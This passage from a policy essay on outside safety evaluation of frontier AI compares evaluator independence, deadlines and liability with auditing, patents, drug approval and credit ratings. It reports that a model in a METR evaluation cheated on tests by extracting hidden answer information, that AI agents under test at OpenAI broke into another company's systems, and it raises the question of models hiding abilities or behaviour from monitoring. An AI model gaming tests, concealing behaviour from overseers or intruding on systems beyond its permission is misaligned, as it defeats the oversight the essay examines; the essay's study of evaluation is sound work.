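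Much of the disagreement is about what METR is supposed to be. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't send the supervisor away, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges's argument is strongest against the comparison with banking, and METR's statement that its spring pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" gives it some support. METR is skilled and can publish most of what it concludes, so the public learns things it otherwise wouldn't, but METR can't make Anthropic act on them.

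### Funding evaluators without letting developers choose them

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator, and discuss how a common fund could collect money, choose qualified evaluators and pay them without burdening taxpayers. Gujarat's reform included a central fund of this kind. No one has yet tried the full arrangement for frontier AI, in which developers contribute to the fund and someone else assigns the evaluators.

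How well a common fund protects honest evaluators depends largely on whether developers have to contribute. Suppose an evaluator has three equal clients, so that honesty is more profitable only if the chance of a dishonest report being exposed is above a third. Suppose instead that six developers each provide a sixth of a common fund, which assigns and pays the evaluators. A developer that dislikes a report can't dismiss the evaluator that wrote it, but can leave the fund if contributions are voluntary. If the fund then cuts every evaluator's budget equally, the one that wrote the report loses a sixth of its income. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 17%, the same threshold as if all six developers were direct clients. The other evaluators also lose a sixth of their income, and may blame their honest colleague. A compulsory levy would remove the threat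 of developers withdrawing their money.

METR's income shows that a different kind of pool can work. Some of it comes from charitable funds that pool money from many donors and let a third party decide on the grants. The sums aren't enormous for the industry. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. But this solves only the problem of fees, because evaluators still need developers to invite them in and give them access.

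### Common terms, equity bans and rotation

Evaluators can also try to agree on minimum terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that covers independence, access and transparency. METR's staff contributed to the standard. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible.

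A shared standard such as AEF-1 could help evaluators in the same way as collective bargaining. An evaluator that insists on its right to publish may lose the work to one that doesn't, so each is under pressure to give up that right. If all of them insist on the same terms, the developer can't avoid those terms by hiring someone else. But a large consultancy that wants to enter the market could stay outside the agreement and accept worse terms, and a developer could then hire it and still call it independent. It is not yet clear whether AEF-1 has changed the terms that any developer offers.

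Equity bans are simpler because outsiders can check share ownership much more easily than friendship or hope of future work. Anthropic already says that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity, and METR's rule against donations from frontier companies' staff has a similar purpose. But a ban would do little about the arrangements that look most troubling. Even without owning shares, Accenture's evaluators could depend on Anthropic's fee, and Goodfire could hope for a better offer from OpenAI.

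Rotation would limit how long an evaluator could stay with one developer, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't keep its auditors honest, although Short and colleagues found that teams new to a factory listed slightly more violations. AI developers haven't tried rotation, and for now there may be too few skilled evaluators to rotate. A new team would also need weeks to learn a company's systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend the opposite, continuous assessment, because models and safeguards change so quickly. One compromise would be to keep the organisation but replace some of its people every few months, which would at least prevent the same evaluators from working alongside the developer's staff indefinitely.

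### The right to report what an evaluator could not check

As one remedy, evaluators already tell readers what the developer removed or withheld. METR did this in November with a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and Apollo's agreement gives it the right to make similar disclosures.

Such a note is more useful the more exact it is. In the earlier example, the developer removed two unfavourable findings out of ten, so readers saw six favourable findings out of eight. If the evaluator adds that the developer removed two findings that mattered to its conclusions, readers can work out that at least 60% of the findings were favourable, which is the true figure in this case. If it writes only that the developer "removed some confidential material", they can't tell whether two findings are missing or twenty. In its spring pilot, METR did not mention some smaller cuts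 that it judged unimportant to its conclusions, so readers also had to trust its judgment about those.

Charnock and colleagues would make these notes routine. They recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and indicate whether any redactions are material. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and would have to provide whatever the evaluator requests unless it gives a specific reason for refusing. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or a similar oversight body, whose members could read evidence that the evaluator can't publish without revealing it to competitors.

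A developer could still agree to all of these terms and end the arrangement after the first report it disliked. Charnock and colleagues want the two sides to settle access, independence and legal protections before work begins. A fixed minimum term would also make it more expensive for the developer to end the arrangement early. Legislation could go further. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028, so a company there will still be able to drop an auditor it dislikes, but it will have to hire another.

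## Deadlines for the reviewer

An evaluator with its own funding and the right to publish can still run out of time. Suppose the evaluator of the invented claim about novices receives the safety case two weeks before launch. The case depends on four supporting claims, each of which takes a week to check properly. The evaluator checks two and takes the developer's word for the other two. Suppose also that the case contains one serious fault, equally likely to be in any of the four claims, and that a proper check of the faulty claim always finds it. The evaluator then has a 50% chance of finding the fault, compared with 100% if it had checked all four claims.

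The real loss is probably larger, because an evaluator in a hurry does the quick checks first. Confirming that the tested model is the one on sale may take an afternoon, while finding out whether the developer's testers drew out the model's full abilities can take weeks. Cutting that longer check short leads mostly to false acceptances, as a lack of skill does.

### When time runs out

At the end of the two weeks, the evaluator has a doubt but no proof. The confidence interval in the developer's trial still reaches 17 points, and a trial big enough to settle the matter would take eight more weeks, so the outcome depends on the default.

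Under one rule, the claim is accepted unless the evaluator gives grounds for refusing it by day 14. A wide interval doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the model goes on sale. Under the opposite rule, the claim is refused unless the evaluator accepts it in time, so the developer has to wait for the bigger trial. The evidence and the evaluator's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

The better default depends on how many of the claims with unfinished reviews are true. Suppose again that the public loses 9 from each false acceptance and 1 from each false rejection. If 70 out of 100 of these claims are true, the public loses 270 from accepting them all and 70 from rejecting them all. If 95 are true, it loses 45 from accepting them all and 95 from rejecting them all. The losses are equal when 90 are true, which matches the public's acceptance threshold of 0.9.

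A default also changes what people do before the deadline. If the evaluator's silence counts as acceptance, the developer gains by answering the evaluator's questions slowly, unless the clock stops while the evaluator waits for an answer. If silence counts as refusal, the developer has good reason to answer quickly, but the evaluator can stall.

Most AI releases in 2026 have the first default in practice, since the developer can launch even if an outside evaluator hasn't finished.

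### Patent examiners with less time

American patent law has the same default, so an examiner who can't give reasons for refusing an application must grant it. This makes patents a good place to study time pressure, as does the fact that the US Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual patent examiners as they were promoted, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the time allocated per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Examiners get an average of nineteen hours per application to read it, search for earlier inventions, write to the applicant and answer the applicant's arguments.

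As a series of promotions cut the time a patent examiner had for each application by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, from a base of roughly two-thirds. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

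Two features of the system make it unlikely that something else caused the change. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't simply receive better inventions. Some promotions and pay rises don't change examination time, which helped Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

The extra patents seem to have been worse. After promotions that left them less time, examiners granted patents to inventions that were less likely to also win protection from the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against refusals by hurried examiners. Time pressure therefore seems to have produced mainly false acceptances, as one would expect given the default.

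An AI evaluator has no legal duty to accept anything, but it is in a similar position to a patent examiner when it has to demonstrate a danger before anyone will act. An evaluator short of time will tend to accept, because only refusing requires much evidence. The size of the effect might be quite different for AI evaluators, because they handle a few large cases while patent examiners handle a steady stream of small ones.

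### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drugs have the opposite default, since a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. A deadline can still pressure the regulator if missing it has serious consequences.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by set dates. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. Congress shortened the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that critics of the law thought it would make the agency too dependent on the companies for money.

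Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why such a deadline might lower the quality of decisions. A missed deadline is visible to everyone and could quickly cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, whereas the consequences of a careless approval are uncertain and slow to appear. An agency can also meet its deadline by refusing a drug or sending the application back, so the pressure doesn't necessarily lead to approvals.

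The deadlines clearly affected the timing of approvals. After the law took effect, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one still under review in its fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the approval rate had fallen by a factor of nearly twelve. There was no such peak before 1992.

Researchers disagree about whether the drugs approved in the rush were less safe. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline, against 3% of other drugs, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these figures. An FDA official also pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's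 *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter conceded that the study had left out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had also omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Near-deadline drugs were thus about three times as likely to have problems, down from nearly five times in the first version. Because only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had problems, misclassifying a few makes a big difference.

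The 2012 study used 337 drugs and more types of safety problem. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes late in the review, when the agency should be settling the warnings on the label and planning how to manage known risks. If so, a rushed reviewer may be right to approve a product and still attach the wrong conditions. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by accepting a model for release without noticing that one of its restrictions doesn't work.

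FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the study contains clear data errors and ignores obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Neither side assigned deadlines at random, and a drug that raises difficult questions is less likely to win approval early, with or without a deadline. The economists worked for the agency being criticized, but that doesn't make them wrong about the data. We can safely conclude that deadlines bunch decisions together, but whether they made American drugs more dangerous is still in doubt.

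### Deadlines without a rule

Reviewers also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined the dates of more than 8,000 approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. American approvals were also about 45% more common in the last ten days of a month than in either the first ten or the middle ten.

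Approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. No regulation explains this pattern. The agencies' formal targets are counted from the date of each application, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported side effects, including deaths, than other drugs for the same kinds of disease. The difference was larger for December approvals in years when the agency had approved few drugs before December and had more catching up to do. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to get a decision that month.

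Side-effect reports are a rough measure of safety, since a drug that more people take collects more of them. The study also has no dates for refusals, so it can't show whether regulators refused more drugs in December as well. Cohen and colleagues suspect that hurried regulators lean towards approval because outsiders judge them by the number of drugs they approve, and because companies and patient groups usually want drugs approved.

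They estimate that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but the estimate is rough and leaves out the patients whom faster approval helped. If regulators are generally too cautious, hurrying in December might move them closer to the right standard. It would still make no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to be next in line at the end of the year.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, the FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals from the 1980s until 1992 took place in December, and that it has spread them out more since. If that is right, much of the American surge predates the formal deadlines. The deadlines may even have reduced it, because they run from the date of each application and so fall on different days for different drugs, rather than all at the end of the year.

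### The case for deadlines

Deadlines exist because delay also does harm. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. If a regulator takes fourteen extra months to approve it, about 1,170 people die who would have lived, and few people will ever connect those deaths to the regulator. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA's critics from the 1970s to the 1990s complained more about slowness than about refusals. Without a deadline, a reviewer can avoid being caught in a false acceptance by never deciding, and people will see the resulting false rejections as diligence.

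Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines explain only part of this drop, because the fees introduced with them also paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. A government that set similar deadlines for AI reviews without adding staff would be adopting only the part of the policy that makes reviews worse.

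Delaying a safe AI model can also do harm, since customers may keep using an older, less safe model. A reviewer with no deadline can keep asking for more tests, which in Henry and Ottaviani's model leads developers to give up on some good products.

How much time a review needs depends on what the extra time would cost and what it would prevent. For patents, Jotwell reports an estimate that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal costs alone. Nobody can make that calculation for AI yet, because there is no comparable record of the faults that hurried evaluations missed.

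### How long AI evaluators get

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described OpenAI shortening the safety testing of new models to meet launch dates. Kalkar and colleagues mention similar reports that developers gave outside evaluators too little time to reach confident conclusions. These accounts date from a time when every developer had promised evaluators little. Even then, the time varied, and METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025.

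Evaluators don't always publish how long they had, so it is hard to tell whether they now get more time. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and listed everything OpenAI had provided, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but didn't say how many days it had. The government's voluntary testing scheme sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can happen when an evaluator's own test doesn't produce a usable answer. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

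| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well have been the best available judgment, but readers who wanted an outside check on OpenAI's claims got a conclusion based partly on OpenAI's own tests.

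METR doesn't blame a shortage of time, but it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A longer evaluation might therefore have let METR rewrite the tasks and try again. METR also asked whether future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from the developer's monitoring. More time would not have helped with this question. METR considers it impossible to check in a traditional evaluation before release, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

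Assessments with that kind of access have generally lasted longer. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic's research, and Apollo has four months at OpenAI. Neither assessment has to end before a particular model goes on sale, which may be why the developers allowed more time.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the process and its limits in unusual detail.

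The original plan allowed two days. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for two days each time, to answer questions about the data and fill gaps that the team had pointed out in its drafts. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI provided a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also learned on that visit that a recurring term in the agents' messages, which it had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of one agent.

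METR writes that both extensions substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report significantly. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public report would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts. METR could ask for more time, but OpenAI decided whether to give it.

Even with six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR warns that these agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. The team also couldn't repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full set of transcripts.

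Other limits had little to do with time. The team couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The team could request data from OpenAI's systems but couldn't retrieve any directly. On the day the first visit began, the two sides agreed to limit the review to seven questions. These didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, which left out related activity before and after the break-in.

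A longer visit under the same agreement would have made the answers to the seven questions more reliable, but it would not have answered the others. Still, METR thinks the investigation set an excellent precedent, and OpenAI let outsiders in while its own staff were still working out what had happened. An investigation that started months later might have had more time, but staff might have remembered less and fewer records might have been left.

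### A date for hiring but none for finishing

The White House accord, which leaves each company to decide what makes an auditor independent, also leaves open how long the audit should take. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists the dates that the six companies accepted:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
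| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| No date | Auditor completes its work |

The auditor doesn't have to rush if the review has no deadline, but the companies can keep releasing models in the meantime. An open-ended review therefore amounts to acceptance by default, with no date by which anyone must object.

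The two dates are also close together. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day and its board committee meets on January 31, the auditor will have had one month. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, that is enough only for the lightest kind of audit, so the committee could have a light audit or a progress report, but hardly a thorough audit. The committee may also struggle to judge controls whose minimum standards are only just in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of the auditor's task, which is to "monitor model safety". That could mean open-ended work, in which case the companies should at least say when the first report is due.

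### Continuous assessment and a record of time spent

Continuous assessment would remove some of the time pressure. An evaluator that already knows a developer's systems doesn't have to spend the first week of a two-week review learning them, and can begin looking at a model months before launch. It can also check later whether a repaired fault has stayed fixed. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra investigations after serious incidents.

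Fixed intervals are easier to write into law. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. But a developer could release a model a week after one assessment and sell it for nearly six months before the next. Kalkar and colleagues warn that one-off checks become outdated as systems change, and want a new assessment whenever a developer deploys an updated version of a model.

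Continuous assessment doesn't eliminate deadlines. The quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend would each have one, and the December approvals suggest that evaluators would hurry to finish work before it. Any finding that might affect a launch will still have to come before the launch. Evaluators with several clients may face several launches in the same month.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two changes to drug approval that could also work for AI. A regulator could be required to spread its decisions over the year, or it could review some products approved in busy periods again before final approval. A second review suits AI fairly well, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after release. It would help much less with a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take those back.

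A simpler reform is for evaluators to publish how long they spent. Suppose two evaluators each report that they found no serious fault, but one had two people for five days and the other had six people for twenty. Without those figures, the two reports look the same. If each person-day has a 2% chance of revealing a serious fault that exists, the first evaluator would find it 18% of the time and the second 91% of the time. A reader who initially saw a 30% chance of a serious fault should lower that to about 26% after the first report, but to about 4% after the second.

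METR's account of its six days at OpenAI gives the dates of each visit, the number of people and the questions they didn't have time to pursue. Publishing a similar note on every pre-release evaluation would take almost no effort and reveal no trade secrets. It would let outsiders see whether testing times were shrinking, which they now have to learn from leaks.

The number of days an evaluator had can be misleading on its own, because an evaluator with $400,000 worth of AI assistance can cover far more material in a week than one without it, though perhaps less reliably. Evaluators should therefore also list the checks they planned but didn't finish, and identify any conclusion that relies on the developer's own tests.

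## Legal liability of the reviewer

An evaluator that lists the checks it didn't finish informs its readers, but it may also create evidence for a later lawsuit against it. If a fault it didn't check for causes harm, the list proves that the evaluator knew the check was unfinished. The list could also protect the evaluator, because nobody who read it can claim to have relied on a complete review. A court would have to decide to whom the evaluator owed a duty and how poor its work had to be to make it liable.

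### Who can sue, and on what standard

The developer that hired the reviewer can sue it for breach of contract, for example if the reviewer leaks trade secrets. People harmed by the model have no contract with the reviewer, so they generally have to persuade a court that the reviewer owed them a duty of care. The state can fine a reviewer, withdraw its licence or prosecute it for fraud.

The evaluator of the invented claim about novices might use a faulty test program and find nothing wrong with the model. The evaluator is negligent if a competent colleague would have noticed the fault. It is reckless if it saw that half the test runs had crashed and signed the report anyway. It commits wilful misconduct if it knows that the model gives novices dangerous help and reports the opposite.

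The choice of liability standard can change a reviewer's acceptance threshold a lot. Suppose the evaluator loses 2 units in embarrassment from a false acceptance and 3 from a false rejection, and loses 50 units from each successful lawsuit against it. Suppose also that out of every 100 false acceptances, a court would find negligence in 30, recklessness in 8, wilful misconduct in 2 and no fault in the other 60.

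| The evaluator must pay for | Average damages per false acceptance | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40% |
| Wilful misconduct only | 1 | 50% |
| Recklessness or worse | 5 | 70% |
| Negligence or worse | 20 | 88% |

These figures hold only if every victim discovers the mistake and sues. If only one in ten did, liability for negligence would add 2 units instead of 20, and the threshold would be 57%.

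An evaluator can avoid paying damages by checking claims more thoroughly, as well as by refusing more of them. Suppose it is liable for negligence and thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true. Accepting the claim costs 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 on average and refusing it costs 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the evaluator refuses. But if it checked so thoroughly that no court would find it negligent, accepting would cost only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, plus the cost of the checks. If the checks cost less than 2, the evaluator does them and accepts the claim, even if they turn up nothing new. If they cost more, it refuses. Liability therefore tends to lead to more checking when checks are cheap and more refusals when they are expensive.

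An evaluator can also offer a narrower or vaguer opinion, such as "we found no evidence of meaningful help in this version, under these conditions". Some narrowing makes the opinion more accurate. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, and would treat a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid result. Narrowing is a way to avoid liability when the evaluator could have answered the wider question and chose not to. Finally, an evaluator can stop offering reviews if it expects to pay more in damages than it earns from its fee.

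### Fewer lawsuits, fewer warnings

In 1995 Congress made auditors less liable. An auditor adds a "going-concern" warning to a company's accounts when it has substantial doubt that the company will stay in business for roughly the next year. The warning annoys the client, but if the company then fails, investors can hardly complain that the auditor didn't warn them. Omitting the warning is similar to accepting a safety claim.

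The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors. It also generally limited an auditor's damages to its share of the blame. If investors lost $100 million and a court put 10% of the blame on the auditor, the auditor's share would be $10 million. It could owe somewhat more if the company was bankrupt and could not pay, but usually far less than the whole loss.

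*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises a study by Geiger and K. Raghunandan of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After allowing for company size and financial condition, they found that auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble once the Act was in force. Auditors gave fewer warnings to failing companies whose finances looked less strained, where they had more room for judgement. Warnings fell even though the Act also wrote into law the auditors' duty to consider a company's survival, which should have pushed them towards more warnings.

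Two later studies found the same pattern. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) examined 1,871 companies in financial difficulty, whether or not they later failed. Auditors were less likely to give a warning in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000. *Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) examined 694 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 2001 and found an especially large drop in warnings from the six biggest audit firms. This fits the liability explanation, since the biggest firms are the most attractive to sue.

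The Act applied to every public company's auditor at once, so these studies have no unaffected group for comparison. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, which may have made auditors more optimistic along with everyone else. The further drop between 1996–97 and 1999–2000 is a little hard to explain by liability, because the law had already changed by then, although auditors may have needed several years to learn how rarely they would now be sued.

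### Caution and accuracy

A study of bankrupt companies can show that auditors missed more failures, but not how many false alarms they avoided, because it leaves out the companies that survived. The 2002 study found fewer warnings among troubled companies in general, so auditors probably missed more failures and also raised fewer false alarms. They became less cautious, which doesn't necessarily mean their accuracy fell.

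Suppose that a reviewer receives 100 safety claims, of which 20 are false. As before, the public loses 9 from each false acceptance and 1 from each false rejection. After a rise in liability, the reviewer might become more cautious or more accurate:

| Reviewer | False claims refused, out of 20 | True claims refused, out of 80 | Chance that a refused claim is false | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
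| Before the change | 10 | 16 | 38% | 106 |
| More cautious | 15 | 40 | 27% | 85 |
| More accurate | 15 | 16 | 48% | 61 |

The cautious reviewer's refusals are now less informative, since more of them are mistakes, but the public is still better off than before because false acceptances do so much damage. If the reviewer refused 70 true claims instead of 40, the public's loss would be 115, and the extra caution would do more harm than good. Someone who counted only false acceptances would see the same improvement in both cases.

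Going-concern warnings could be much more accurate. *There's No Place Like Home* cites repeated findings that auditors warn before only about half of bankruptcies. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* examined 2,921 companies that received their first warning between 1999 and 2015 and found that only 16.8% went bankrupt within a year. The other warnings weren't all mistakes, because a company can be in real danger and survive.

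A law can also directly require more checking. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to do more extensive procedures, and Foster and Ward found that audit opinions then became more useful for distinguishing distressed companies that failed within a year from those that didn't. The Act also changed much else about auditing, so the extra procedures may not account for all of the improvement.

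### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made rating agencies more liable. Agencies had usually defended themselves by arguing that a rating is an opinion, which American law protects as free speech. Investors therefore had to prove that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. The new law let investors sue if the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Securities and Exchange Commission could also suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate.

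In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds from before and after the Act, excluding those of financial companies. With other factors held constant, the odds that a bond had a low, speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high, and the probability of one rose by about 14 percentage points.

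Investors also seemed to react less to downgrades. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the Act and by 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.5% to 1.2%, though the evidence for this change is weaker. Upgrades moved bond prices about as much as before. Agencies don't get sued for rating a sound bond too low, and Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that they marked bonds down to protect themselves and that investors gave the downgrades less weight as a result.

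The effects were concentrated in industries where Fitch had a small market share, and there the odds of a false warning rose roughly eightfold. Dimitrov and colleagues compared industries by Fitch's share because Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully where they faced less competition.

The raw averages moved the other way as the economy recovered. The average rating improved by one step and false warnings fell from 45% to 39% of ratings, so the result depends on how well Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for the companies' better finances. They also count a speculative rating as a false warning if the company doesn't default within a year, which is severe because such a rating means higher risk and doesn't predict default in that time. They got similar results when they allowed two years.

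A more serious limitation is that no bond in their sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so by that measure the agencies had no false acceptances to eliminate. The study could therefore detect the drawbacks of extra caution but little of its benefit. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) report another drawback in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*. Companies with low ratings, which had the most to fear from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

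Researchers have since disagreed about whether ratings became less informative. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023) separated the years before the financial crisis from the crisis itself, when downgrades had moved prices most. Dimitrov and colleagues had put both in their "before" period, although they adjusted for economic conditions. Downgrades after the Act moved the prices of simple bonds by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points more than downgrades before the crisis had. Jankowitsch and colleagues found no significant change for complex bonds, such as those of banks or companies with many lines of business. They also cite a 2020 study by Toscano, who agreed that agencies had become more protective of their reputations but found that their ratings had become more informative.

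Even the improvement for simple bonds may not be due to liability alone. Dodd-Frank also required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, so an uninformative high rating became less valuable. Jankowitsch and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from bonds with little insurer or mutual fund ownership. Those investors still had to use ratings, so the change in the rules affected them less.

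The difference between simple and complex bonds fits the idea that liability makes reviewers check more only where checking is easy. Many questions about AI models take a lot of work to check. Liability might lead evaluators to repeat a developer's standard tests more carefully, but on harder questions, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, it might only make them hedge.

Dodd-Frank also showed that reviewers can refuse to take part. One provision made rating agencies liable as experts if they consented to having their ratings included in the official documents for new securities. The agencies refused, and the market for asset-backed securities, which depended on those ratings, froze until the SEC suspended the provision for such securities. The provision still applied to corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided liability by continuing to withhold consent. If a law required AI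 audits but exposed auditors to more liability than they would accept, they could also refuse, and the government might have to give way.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

A certifier can be liable to thousands of people who never hired it. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired a subsidiary of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its "notified body". A notified body is a private firm that a European government designates to check medical devices against European Union rules. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times, and certified the design of the implants in 2004 and 2009.

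From October 2002, PIP used a silicone gel that TÜV had not approved. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation two weeks later. AP reported that PIP couldn't pay damages, so the women took their claims to TÜV.

TÜV's auditors had examined PIP's procedures and documents, including those of its purchasing department. They had not tested finished implants, and TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) maintains that this was not their job. The judgment of France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), describes a mismatch they missed between PIP's gel purchases and its production. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left those of the approved gel unchanged. In 2004 it bought none of the approved gel and still made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous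 three years together.

In 2017 the European Union's top court ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported this as a defeat for the German patient who had brought the case. But the court also ruled that a notified body must take all necessary steps once there are signs that a device may not meet the rules.

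French courts found TÜV at fault on that second half. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that a year without gel purchases was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV objected that matching gel purchases to output would have meant checking many raw materials, product lines and old stocks at every audit, which it said made sense only if something already looked wrong. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009. But the auditors had told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of an audit. This weakens TÜV's objection, because the warning sign was in records the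 auditors were already reviewing.

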